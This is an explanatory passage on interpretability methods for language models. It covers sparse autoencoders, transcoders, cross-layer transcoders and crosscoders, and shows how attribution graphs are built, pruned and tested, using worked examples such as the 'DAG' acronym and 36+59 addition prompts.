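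The problem depends heavily on how the SAE selects active features. With ReLU, a feature that crosses the cutoff grows gradually from zero instead of jumping. On a pair of ReLU SAEs, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. JumpReLU features jump at their thresholds, but Li didn't test them.

The margin graph loses its advantage over the standard graph when many features change together. When all 16 active features were removed at once, its error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. It is also slower than a direct test at moderate scale. For 48 interventions on one graphics processor, rerunning the block took 2.9 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3. The margin graph is mainly useful for showing which features are close to switching.

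### Why better feature predictions gave worse output predictions

Li also tested whether the margin graph predicts the model's behavior on subject-verb agreement, measured as the change in the score of the correct verb relative to the incorrect one. Li inserted each graph's predicted feature strengths into layer 4, kept the SAE's error from before the intervention, and ran the rest of the model.

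| Strengths inserted at layer 4 | Mean error in the verb score |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact strengths after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

Even using the exact strengths did worse than assuming that nothing had changed, because the SAE's error changes too. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the three directions are perpendicular and the layer's activation is 5A + 3B + 2.9C. The SAE can keep only two features, so it rebuilds 5A + 3B and leaves 2.9C as its error. The intervention changes the activation to 5A + 2.8B + 2.9C. The SAE now rebuilds 5A + 2.9C, and its error becomes 2.8B.

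Inserting the correct new strengths but keeping the old error gives 5A + 2.9C + 2.9C, or 5A + 5.8C, which counts C twice and omits B. The standard graph's strengths are wrong, but adding the old error to them gives 5A + 2.8B + 2.9C, which is exactly the model's activation.

The measurements fit this explanation. On the public TopK pairs, the features that switched on or off implied a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation, and the change in the error cancelled the excess. Much of the switching therefore seems to come from the SAE's limit on active features, and the model's activation changes less than the switching suggests. The output test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs. Li leaves open whether better predictions of feature strengths would make circuits more faithful.

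The errors also matter when an explanation crosses several layers. Li predicted features two layers ahead by converting the middle layer's change into features and back, which discards the change in its error. The predictions were nearly useless, with a median prediction error of 0.996 even when the middle features were exactly right. Passing the full activation change through both blocks reduced the prediction error to 0.053. This supports David's complaint about stringing local descriptions together, at least for chains that leave out the errors. Sparse feature circuits keep the errors as nodes, so some paths run through parts nobody can label.

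### Comparing graphs from different training seeds

Two SAEs trained with different seeds learn partly different features, so their attribution graphs look different too. Li asked how much of one graph could be recovered from the other. The method writes each decoder direction of SAE A as a combination of up to 32 decoder directions of SAE B, and does the same for the encoders. In matrix form, D_A = D_B M and E_A = N E_B, where M and N hold the weights of the combinations. If both equations hold exactly, substituting them into the formula for A's virtual weights gives

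W_A = N W_B M

so one graph follows from the other without any matching of individual features. In practice the equations hold only approximately. Li scored the result as one minus the squared error divided by the squared size of the original graph, so 1 is perfect.

Over the whole graph, combinations of features scored 0.57, compared with 0.22 for one-to-one pairs. Only 20% of the decoder directions had a good match in a single feature of the other SAE. This agrees with Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained with different seeds often represent the same region of activation space with different directions.

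Published graphs usually show only active features, so the rule for selecting them matters here too. For the connections between A's active features, the score was 0.85 when Li could use all of B's features, but 0.47 when only B's active features were available. Most of the missing information was in features just below B's cutoff. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. Two SAEs with the same initial weights but a different order of training data showed nearly the same drop, from 0.85 to 0.51. Two graphs with different active features can therefore represent much the same connections, and comparing only those features will overstate how much the graphs differ.

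## Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them from an earlier layer. A transcoder approximates a step of that computation by predicting an MLP block's output from its input.

Others had proposed transcoders before, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, made the first thorough study of them. Their transcoder has the same two steps as an SAE with ReLU, but x is now the vector that enters the MLP block:

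z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The sparsity penalty is also the same. Only the target differs, because training compares the result with the block's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + …)

A transcoder is an MLP block in its own right, with a hidden layer that is much wider than the original's and mostly inactive.

Imitating the block doesn't seem to make features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE ones. On three small models, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with a similar number of active features. That comparison may slightly favor transcoders, because the team tuned the learning rate on transcoders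 and used it for both.

### Separating the weights from the input

Suppose patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP block activates a certain feature after it. The gradient through the original block changes with every prompt, so SAEs can't determine in general whether a feature for English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature stays off on some prompts where the Polish feature is active.

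With transcoders, the contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j at the same token is the product that Ge and colleagues use in their linear computation graphs:

contribution = zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The strength zᵢ(x) depends on the input, while the dot product of the decoder and encoder vectors depends only on the trained weights.

If the dot product is 0.5 for the Polish feature and 0.4 for the English one, both push the later feature up on every prompt. At a strength of 2, they contribute 1 and 0.8. We can therefore answer the question about English surnames from the weights alone. Answering the other question also requires the remaining inputs. If a third feature has a dot product of −1 and is active at strength 1, it cancels the Polish feature's contribution, and the later feature can stay off.

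The connections still depend on the input through attention weights and normalisation. Dunefsky and colleagues, like Ge and colleagues, treat the attention weights as given.

The same arithmetic can link a feature to the vocabulary. The dot product of the feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding measures how strongly that token would directly activate the feature. The paper calls the resulting ranking of tokens a de-embedding. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first block, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

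To test how far this kind of analysis can go, the researchers picked random features and tried to work out their meaning without reading any text that activated them. One feature in the ninth layer received strong contributions from semicolon features at the current token, as well as contributions from features at earlier tokens for years such as 1973, an opening bracket and surnames. They guessed that it fires on semicolons inside academic citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

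Interpreting the weights alone is harder in larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues found that interference between features often made the input-independent weights less interpretable than graphs for individual prompts. For two-digit addition, they could interpret the weights clearly only after restricting them to features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums.

### The greater-than study

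GPT-2 Small tends to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues had already traced this behaviour to particular neurons, especially in the eleventh of the model's twelve MLP blocks, so it was a good test for transcoders.

Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 versions of the prompt, from 1700 to 1799, and looked for the features in that block whose strength varied most. These features received their main input from features in the first block, through one attention head in the previous layer. The top tokens for those first-block features were two-digit numbers, which is notable because only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The features in the eleventh block respond to years in a certain range and raise the scores of the years that follow.

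The team then kept only the most variable features, set the rest to zero and measured how well the model still preferred later years. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, while reaching the same level took many more neurons. But the advantage disappeared when the team added the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally and sharply reduced performance. Even without that feature, the transcoder didn't fully match the original block.

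### Skip transcoders

When its input changes slightly, a transcoder with 32 active features can change its output along at most 32 directions, while a real MLP block can respond along hundreds. Some of that response is simple, as in the GPT-2 block that Whipp found to be almost perfectly linear, but a plain transcoder still has to use features to approximate a linear map.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore add a matrix that connects the input directly to the output:

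f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The matrix W_skip handles the linear part, leaving the sparse features to learn the rest. The table below compares this skip transcoder with SAEs trained on MLP outputs and, for Pythia, with a plain transcoder. All have 32 active features. The detection score measures how often a language model can tell from a feature's description whether a text activates that feature, so guessing would score 50%. The loss increase is how much worse the original model predicts text with the substitute in place.

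| Model | Detection: SAE | Detection: plain | Detection: skip | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: plain | Loss increase: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The plain transcoder damaged Pythia's predictions slightly more than the SAE did, so its advantage here is in the descriptions. The skip transcoder did better on both measures. Feature absorption was about equally common in all three designs.

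The skip connection is linear, so contributions still add up exactly, but it sends part of the block's computation through a matrix with no labelled features, which is a drawback for attribution. Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting that matrix to future work. They expect skip transcoders to be good for tracing circuits but did not test this.

### Cross-layer transcoders

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same feature can appear in several layers. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which their per-layer transcoders (PLTs) produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. Anyone tracing the answer has to follow all seven steps, and the path is broken if the dictionary lacks one of the features.

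Their solution is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the strengths of that layer's features are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of all layers up to ℓ write there:

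ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. It can therefore add different things at different depths. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between ŷ^ℓ and the real MLP output y^ℓ, summed over the layers. The sparsity loss is

λ × the sum over all features of tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × aᵢ)

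Here aᵢ is the feature's strength, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all its decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1. With c and the decoder length both at 1, strengths of 1, 3 and 6 give tanh values of 0.76, 0.995 and almost exactly 1. Strengthening an already strong feature therefore barely raises the penalty, which comes close to counting active features. Including the decoder length serves the same purpose as fixing it at one in an SAE.

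This penalty is lower when repeated features are merged into one. Suppose three successive MLP blocks each add one unit of the same Copenhagen direction. Three separate features of strength 1 would have a total penalty of 3 × 0.76, or 2.28. A single feature with three decoder vectors of length 1 has a joint length of about 1.73 and a penalty of 0.94. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT replaced the whole seven-step chain with features in layer 1, although the original model may well go through the steps that the CLT skips. Some features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write all the way to the last layer, and most fall somewhere in between.

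The extra decoders make CLTs computationally demanding. A model with 16 layers needs 16 encoders but 136 decoders, because each layer's features need a separate decoder for that layer and for every later one. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. A full set of decoders of that size has about 18 billion weights, many times the number in the language model. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Saving the model's activations would have taken about 20 terabytes of storage, which the team compressed to around 4. CLT-Forge's CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama explained roughly 70–80% of the variance in the activations they reconstructed.

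### How crosscoders differ

A crosscoder also shares features between layers, and the two are easy to confuse. Its features read from all the layers at once and write back to all of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, write a crosscoder over layers 1 to L as

z = S(ReLU(E₁ᵀx₁ + E₂ᵀx₂ + … + E_Lᵀx_L + b))

x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ z + b_ℓ

where S is a selection rule such as TopK. Like an SAE, the crosscoder rebuilds the activations that it reads. It can't stand in for the model's MLP blocks during a run, because computing its features at an early layer requires activations from later ones. In a CLT, information only flows forward.

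Demou and colleagues tested whether crosscoders find features that several layers share, as they are meant to. They used crosscoders with 16,384 features that covered eight places in the middle of four small language models. They removed one layer at a time from the crosscoder's input and measured the relative change in each feature's strength. A feature's score is the sum of these changes divided by the largest one, and it ranges from 1 (the feature depends on a single layer) to 8 (it depends equally on all of them). For example, if removing one layer changes a feature by 80%, removing another changes it by 40% and removing any of the others has no effect, the score is 1.5.

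The average was about 2, so most features depended effectively on only one or two layers. Applying the same formula to the lengths of the decoder weights gives an average above 7, which misleadingly makes the features look evenly spread across layers. Features that depended on one layer tended to detect digits, punctuation or fragments of words, while those that depended on many responded to ideas such as US states and cities.

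The researchers traced the problem to the training objective, which doesn't reward a feature for using several layers. Their alternative ties each feature's weights together across layers and randomly hides layers during training. It roughly doubled the average score and reduced reconstruction error by 25–50% compared with ordinary crosscoders. The finding is a reason not to judge from decoder weights alone how many layers a feature involves, although it doesn't apply directly to CLTs, whose features read from a single layer by design.

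### Replacing the MLP blocks of a language model

The most demanding test of a set of transcoders is to run the model with all its MLP blocks replaced by transcoders. In this replacement model, attention works as usual, but each layer receives the imperfect outputs of the layers before it, so errors can build up.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Their largest CLT has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) did worse. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active features per token.

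The 50% figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the prompts. They kept only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude "boring" tokens. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Barez and colleagues still cite the figure in their November 2026 survey.

Other results look better, but the tests differ. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a GPT-2 Small CLT with 589,824 features, 79 of them active per token. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. That test used 50 prompts for each stage of the memory tasks, so it is weak evidence about general text.

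*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) covers much larger models. Its transcoders account for the difference between a base model and a version trained to reason at length. With these transcoders in place, models of 7 and 32 billion parameters stayed coherent for thousands of tokens, and the larger one nearly matched the reasoning model's accuracy. Modelling what changed between two versions is easier than modelling entire MLP blocks, but these results show that a sparse substitute can keep working throughout a long generation.

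Even when a CLT closely matches the outputs of the neurons it replaces, its features may compute them differently. Goodfire used its CLT to revisit the greater-than task. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that lower the scores of years before the one in the prompt and raise the scores of those after it, whatever that year is. On the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" instead promoted years above about 12 regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even if the starting year were 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted answers from about 10 to 30. This is partly because Goodfire selected the features from a single example with the year 1711.

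### Vision, image generation and proteins

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained CLTs on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. CLIP's vision transformer gives each patch of an image its own token and adds one summary token that it uses to produce its answer. The table gives the accuracy of the version with 32-pixel patches after the researchers replaced the MLPs in all 12 layers.

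| Test set | Original | CLT, summary token only | CLT, all tokens | PLTs, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.74% | 51.12% | 53.89% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 43.36% | 39.12% | 39.54% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.86% | 68.90% | 70.10% |

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders for the summary token alone does not lower accuracy, but this is a weak test because the original MLPs still process every patch. Replacing them for all tokens lowers accuracy by up to 11.5 percentage points, even though the CLTs explain about 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs. PLTs lower accuracy slightly less than CLTs do. The drop is smaller with 16-pixel patches, where the best CLT lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy from 84.34% to 83.12%.

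The CLT's separate decoders also let researchers measure how much each layer contributes to the final one. For patch tokens, most of a layer's output came from its own features, so the links between layers added little. For the summary token, features from many layers contributed. On ImageNet-100, removing the highest-scoring source layer for each image reduced accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four layers preserved accuracy.

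Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (*DifFRACT*, 2026) used per-layer transcoders on FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in four steps. They trained 32 transcoders, one for each text and image MLP in 16 of the model's blocks, and left the other 41 blocks unchanged. Six transcoders took about ten hours to train on one H100, so the whole set would take roughly 50 to 60 hours. Each transcoder receives the current noise-removal step as an input. When the researchers left out this input in two layers, the text transcoders had about twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

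With all 32 in place, the model produced recognisably similar pictures. Over 512 prompts, the mean cosine similarity between the original and replacement results was 0.78, measured on the compressed images before final decoding. The pictures kept their overall composition, object positions and style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

CLTs had their clearest advantage over PLTs in a protein model. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, used ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer for amino acid sequences. The original model sorted proteins into families with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the CLT replacement and 0.50 for the PLTs. The gap was much narrower for predicting how mutations affect a protein's function, where the rank correlation with laboratory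 measurements was 0.50 for the original, 0.41 for the CLT and 0.38 for the PLTs.

These scores come from an easier test than the one on the 18-layer model, because Tsui and colleagues kept every attention head's output at its value in the original ESM2. When they computed attention from the CLT's own outputs instead, errors accumulated from layer to layer and performance fell substantially.

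## Building and reading an attribution graph

A replacement model can't be used to explain the original model's next-token prediction if it predicts a different token. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected copy of the replacement model, called the local replacement model, whose activations and output exactly match those of the original model. An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features in this copy affect one another and the output on that prompt.

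### From a prompt to a list of nodes

The construction has four steps:

1. Run the prompt through the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors, and the input and output of every MLP block.
2. Compute the strengths of the CLT's features from those inputs, and put the CLT's output in place of each MLP block's.
3. Fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.
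4. At every layer and token position, add back the reconstruction error, as sparse feature circuits do. Here the error is the real MLP output minus the CLT's estimate.

Each corrected MLP output equals the original one, so the residual stream and the final scores also match the original model's. They would match even if the CLT's features were useless, because the errors would make up for whatever the features missed.

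The graph has four kinds of node:

- **Token nodes** stand for the embeddings of the words in the prompt.
- **Feature nodes** stand for active features. A feature that is active at two token positions has two nodes.
- **Error nodes** stand for the reconstruction errors. They have no inputs, because the local replacement model treats them as constants.
- **Output nodes** stand for likely next tokens. The open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe includes the ten likeliest tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability.

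Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so the graph for a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes and can have millions of edges.

### What an edge measures

An edge from a source node s to a target node t is the source's activation multiplied by a virtual weight:

edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

The virtual weight adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. These routes run along the residual stream and through attention heads, but not through other features. As with SAEs, the weight is a product of decoder, Jacobian and encoder, but the Jacobian now contains only the residual stream, the fixed attention and the fixed normalisation, all of which are linear. One backward pass from a target gives all the edges into it, so the compute needed to build a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features.

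Suppose the source is a feature in layer 1 with a strength of 2, and the target is a feature in layer 4 at the same token. The source has separate decoder vectors for layers 1, 2 and 3. If we ignore normalisation and attention, and the dot products of these vectors with the target's encoder vector are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the virtual weight is their sum, 0.5. The edge weight is then 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the source were at an earlier token, its contribution would have to pass through attention heads, each of which would scale it by a fixed attention weight.

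Suppose the target also receives 0.8 from a token node and −0.2 from an error node. Its input is then 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. In general, a feature's input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges, because every step between the sources and that threshold is linear. The same is true in the linear computation graphs of Ge and colleagues.

The sum describes the feature's input but doesn't predict how the feature would respond to a change, since removing one source can push it below its threshold and switch it off. The edges are also exact only for this prompt, because the attention weights, normalisation factors and errors are specific to it. Even on the same prompt, the original model can respond to an intervention differently from the copy, because the copy's errors stay constant. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point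 and diverges from it further away.

### Influence along all paths

An edge measures only a direct effect, and most early features affect the output through other features. To measure influence along every path, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for its target. The edges of 1, 0.8 and −0.2 become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Let A be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the paths of one step, A² the paths of two steps, and so on, so the total influence is

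B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because the graph has no loops.

In an example graph, the output gets 0.6 of its input from a feature and 0.4 from an error node, E1. The feature gets 0.5 of its input from a token and 0.5 from a second error node, E2.

| Node | Influence in one step | Influence in two steps | Total influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
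| Feature | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| E1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Token | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| E2 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 |

Two scores summarise how much of such a graph the features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. Here it is 0.3, the token's total influence, and the other 0.7 starts at E1 or E2.

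The completeness score looks at each node's inputs separately. It takes the share that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, and averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The output node itself has a weight equal to its probability, which is 1 in this example. Its explained share is 0.6. The feature has a weight of 0.6 and an explained share of 0.5:

completeness = (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.5625

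Completeness counts the step from the feature to the output even though half of the feature's input is unexplained, so it is higher than the replacement score, which counts only paths with no gaps.

Neither score measures whether people can understand the features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph made from all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1, since it has no reconstruction errors. Influence also ignores signs. If one path raises the output's score and another lowers it by the same amount, both count as influential, so a node with high influence may lower the answer's score.

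### Pruning

To make a graph readable, the researchers rank its nodes by influence on the output and keep just enough of the top ones to account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. They then rank the remaining edges the same way and keep 98% of their influence. An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence. In the example above, the edge from the token to the feature scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

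The table gives the results for a prompt asking for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". Pruned nodes count as errors in the completeness score.

| Share of node influence kept | Completeness | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% removes more than three quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. Halving the remaining graph lowers it by another 0.12. Ameisen and colleagues say their hand-picked thresholds are arbitrary, but other papers have adopted them, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). With the default settings, a graph typically loses about 90% of its nodes and 99.8% of its edges. For long prompts, researchers can avoid computing the full graph by starting at the output and repeatedly tracing back from the nodes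 with the most influence so far.

Researchers can also get smaller graphs by training transcoders with fewer active features. In a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations compared this approach with pruning and found that combining them works best. They recommend training transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

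### Graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

The choice of transcoder affects the graph too. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for the 18-layer model, using dictionaries with 10 million features:

| Prompt | Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Examiner interviews are available via" | Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| "Examiner interviews are available via" | Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
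| An analogy about capital cities | Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The CLT and PLT graphs have almost the same completeness, so a typical node isn't much better explained in the CLT graph. Path length alone can produce the gap in replacement scores. If 80% of each node's input is error-free, a two-step path is error-free 0.8² = 64% of the time, and a four-step path only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time.

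But a high replacement score doesn't show that the original model takes the shorter path. The model may go through steps that the CLT skips, as with the Copenhagen chain.

The joint review found the same general advantage for CLTs on GPT-2, even when both kinds of transcoder had the same number of parameters. PLTs weren't dramatically worse, though. The review also tested skip transcoders, which Paulo and colleagues had expected to suit circuit tracing. On GPT-2, these had lower reconstruction errors than ordinary PLTs but no better replacement scores, perhaps because the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers.

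In another experiment, skip transcoders were trained further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Reducing reconstruction error or matching the original's predictions more closely does not guarantee a graph that is easier to trace.

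### Reading the "DAG" graph

The two graphs below are successes, but many graphs are harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". This is a single token, so the model has to work out all three letters before it writes any of them. The simplified graph has three main paths:

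- "Digital" feeds features that promote tokens starting with D.
- "Analytics" feeds features that promote tokens with A in second place.
- "Group" feeds features that promote tokens with G in third place.

Attention heads carry the information from each word to the last position. There, the features for the separate letters feed features that promote "DA" followed by another letter, and then features that promote "DAG". Each word also has a direct edge to the output through attention alone. Other features detect that the text is in an acronym, or in one that begins with N. The word "National" has very little influence. The researchers suspect it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain.

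Each box in this diagram is a supernode, a group of features. To calculate the strength of an arrow between two boxes, the researchers find what share of each target feature's input comes from the source box, then average these shares across the features in the target box. Features that receive more of their input from outside their own box count for more in the average.

To test the diagram, the researchers reversed the sign of every feature in a supernode, so that a strength of 3 became −3, and reran the original model with its attention patterns fixed. Suppressing a word's features suppressed the features for its letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for "DA", as expected from the graph.

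Some of this agreement is automatic because, with attention fixed, intervening on a supernode changes its direct target features through the same linear connections that the graph uses. Effects further along the path are better evidence because they depend on how the original model's MLP blocks respond.

The effect of an intervention also depends on its strength. Reversing the "A in second place" supernode had little effect on the output, and the effect became clear only when the researchers multiplied the supernode's strength by −5. This supernode acts on the output indirectly and contains one feature, compared with six in the supernode for D. A weak result from one supernode therefore doesn't show that its path is unimportant.

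### Reading the graph for 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The attribution graph for this prompt shows several parallel calculations. One path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "6 + 9" lookup feature, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. Other paths approximate the size of the sum with different degrees of precision. For example, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to features for sums near 92.

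The paths then combine. A sum that is near 92 and ends in 5 is most likely 95, since 85 and 105 are further away. The features for the approximate size and the last digit feed into a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the answer. Almost no feature represents the complete solution until the last few layers.

The interventions largely separated the two kinds of path. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 weakened the "6 + 9" feature and the features for sums ending in 5 and 95, while the features for sums near 92 mostly stayed active. The model then confidently answered 98. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the features for the size of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path.

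The graph predicted which part of the answer would change but not what it would change to. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 made the model answer 91. The fact that 9 + 9 ends in 8 seems to explain the answer 98, but by the same logic this suppression should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

The spread of the model's answers also fits the graph. Suppressing the "6 + 9" feature spread the answers over about five numbers, as expected if the model had lost the sum's last digit but still had a good estimate of its size. Suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range.

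The joint review points to a different account of addition by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs show no such helix. Transcoders are trained to preserve information, not geometry, so they may break a smooth shape into many separate lookup features. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts related because the helix also represents a number's size and last digits separately. They acknowledge that CLT features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

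### Weights that hold for every prompt

The graph for 36 + 59 doesn't show directly how the model adds any two numbers. The joint review describes such graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A more general description has to come from the part of the virtual weight that stays the same on every prompt. This is the connection that runs straight along the residual stream, without passing through attention:

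Vₛₜ = (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers before t) · (t's encoder vector)

On a given prompt, an edge equals this weight times the source's activation, plus whatever attention heads contribute.

For addition, the weights show a more general version of the same mechanism. Features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the "6 + 9" feature, the "7 + 8" feature, and features for other pairs. Features for individual numbers feed these lookup features, which feed features that represent the sum at various levels of precision. The researchers could see this pattern because they had left out features that are rarely active on addition prompts.

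Without such a restriction, interference hides much of the structure. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games were to unrelated concepts. The team also checked a sample of 1,000 addition features on about 150 million tokens and found that a significant share of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together. The team treats this as suggestive evidence, since a larger sample of tokens might include rare ones on which both features are active.

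One way to filter out interference is to multiply each virtual weight by how active the source tends to be when the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERAₛₜ = Vₛₜ × (average of aₛ × aₜ) / (average of aₜ)

The fraction is the source's average strength, with more weight on tokens where the target is strong. Suppose three features connect to the same target:

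| Source feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average strength | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Related | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Always switches the target off | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The adjustment removes the unrelated feature and keeps the related one. For the game feature, it filtered out many unrelated concepts and kept an "Ultimate frisbee" feature. But it also removes the inhibitor, because a feature that always silences the target is never active alongside it. The inhibitor's connection may be the most important of the three. TWERA can also rank a tiny virtual weight highly if the two features are often active together, so the ranking reflects which features occur together as well as how they are connected.

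### Open tools and other uses

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method on 29 May 2025. The circuit-tracer library computes, prunes and displays graphs, and lets users run interventions. It handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. On the website Neuronpedia, users can run the same analysis on some small models without programming, and they had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint review. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate library called Attribute, and the CLT-Forge library of Draye and colleagues both trains CLTs and computes graphs.

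These tools let other researchers repeat the original experiments on public models. Hanna and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B and again found features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". They then multiplied the strengths of the Texas features by −4 and inserted California features at ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

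Such large changes are common in these experiments. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the changes are needed because the chosen features capture only part of a mechanism. The result is good evidence that the features can control which state the model uses, but weaker evidence about how much they contribute at normal strength.

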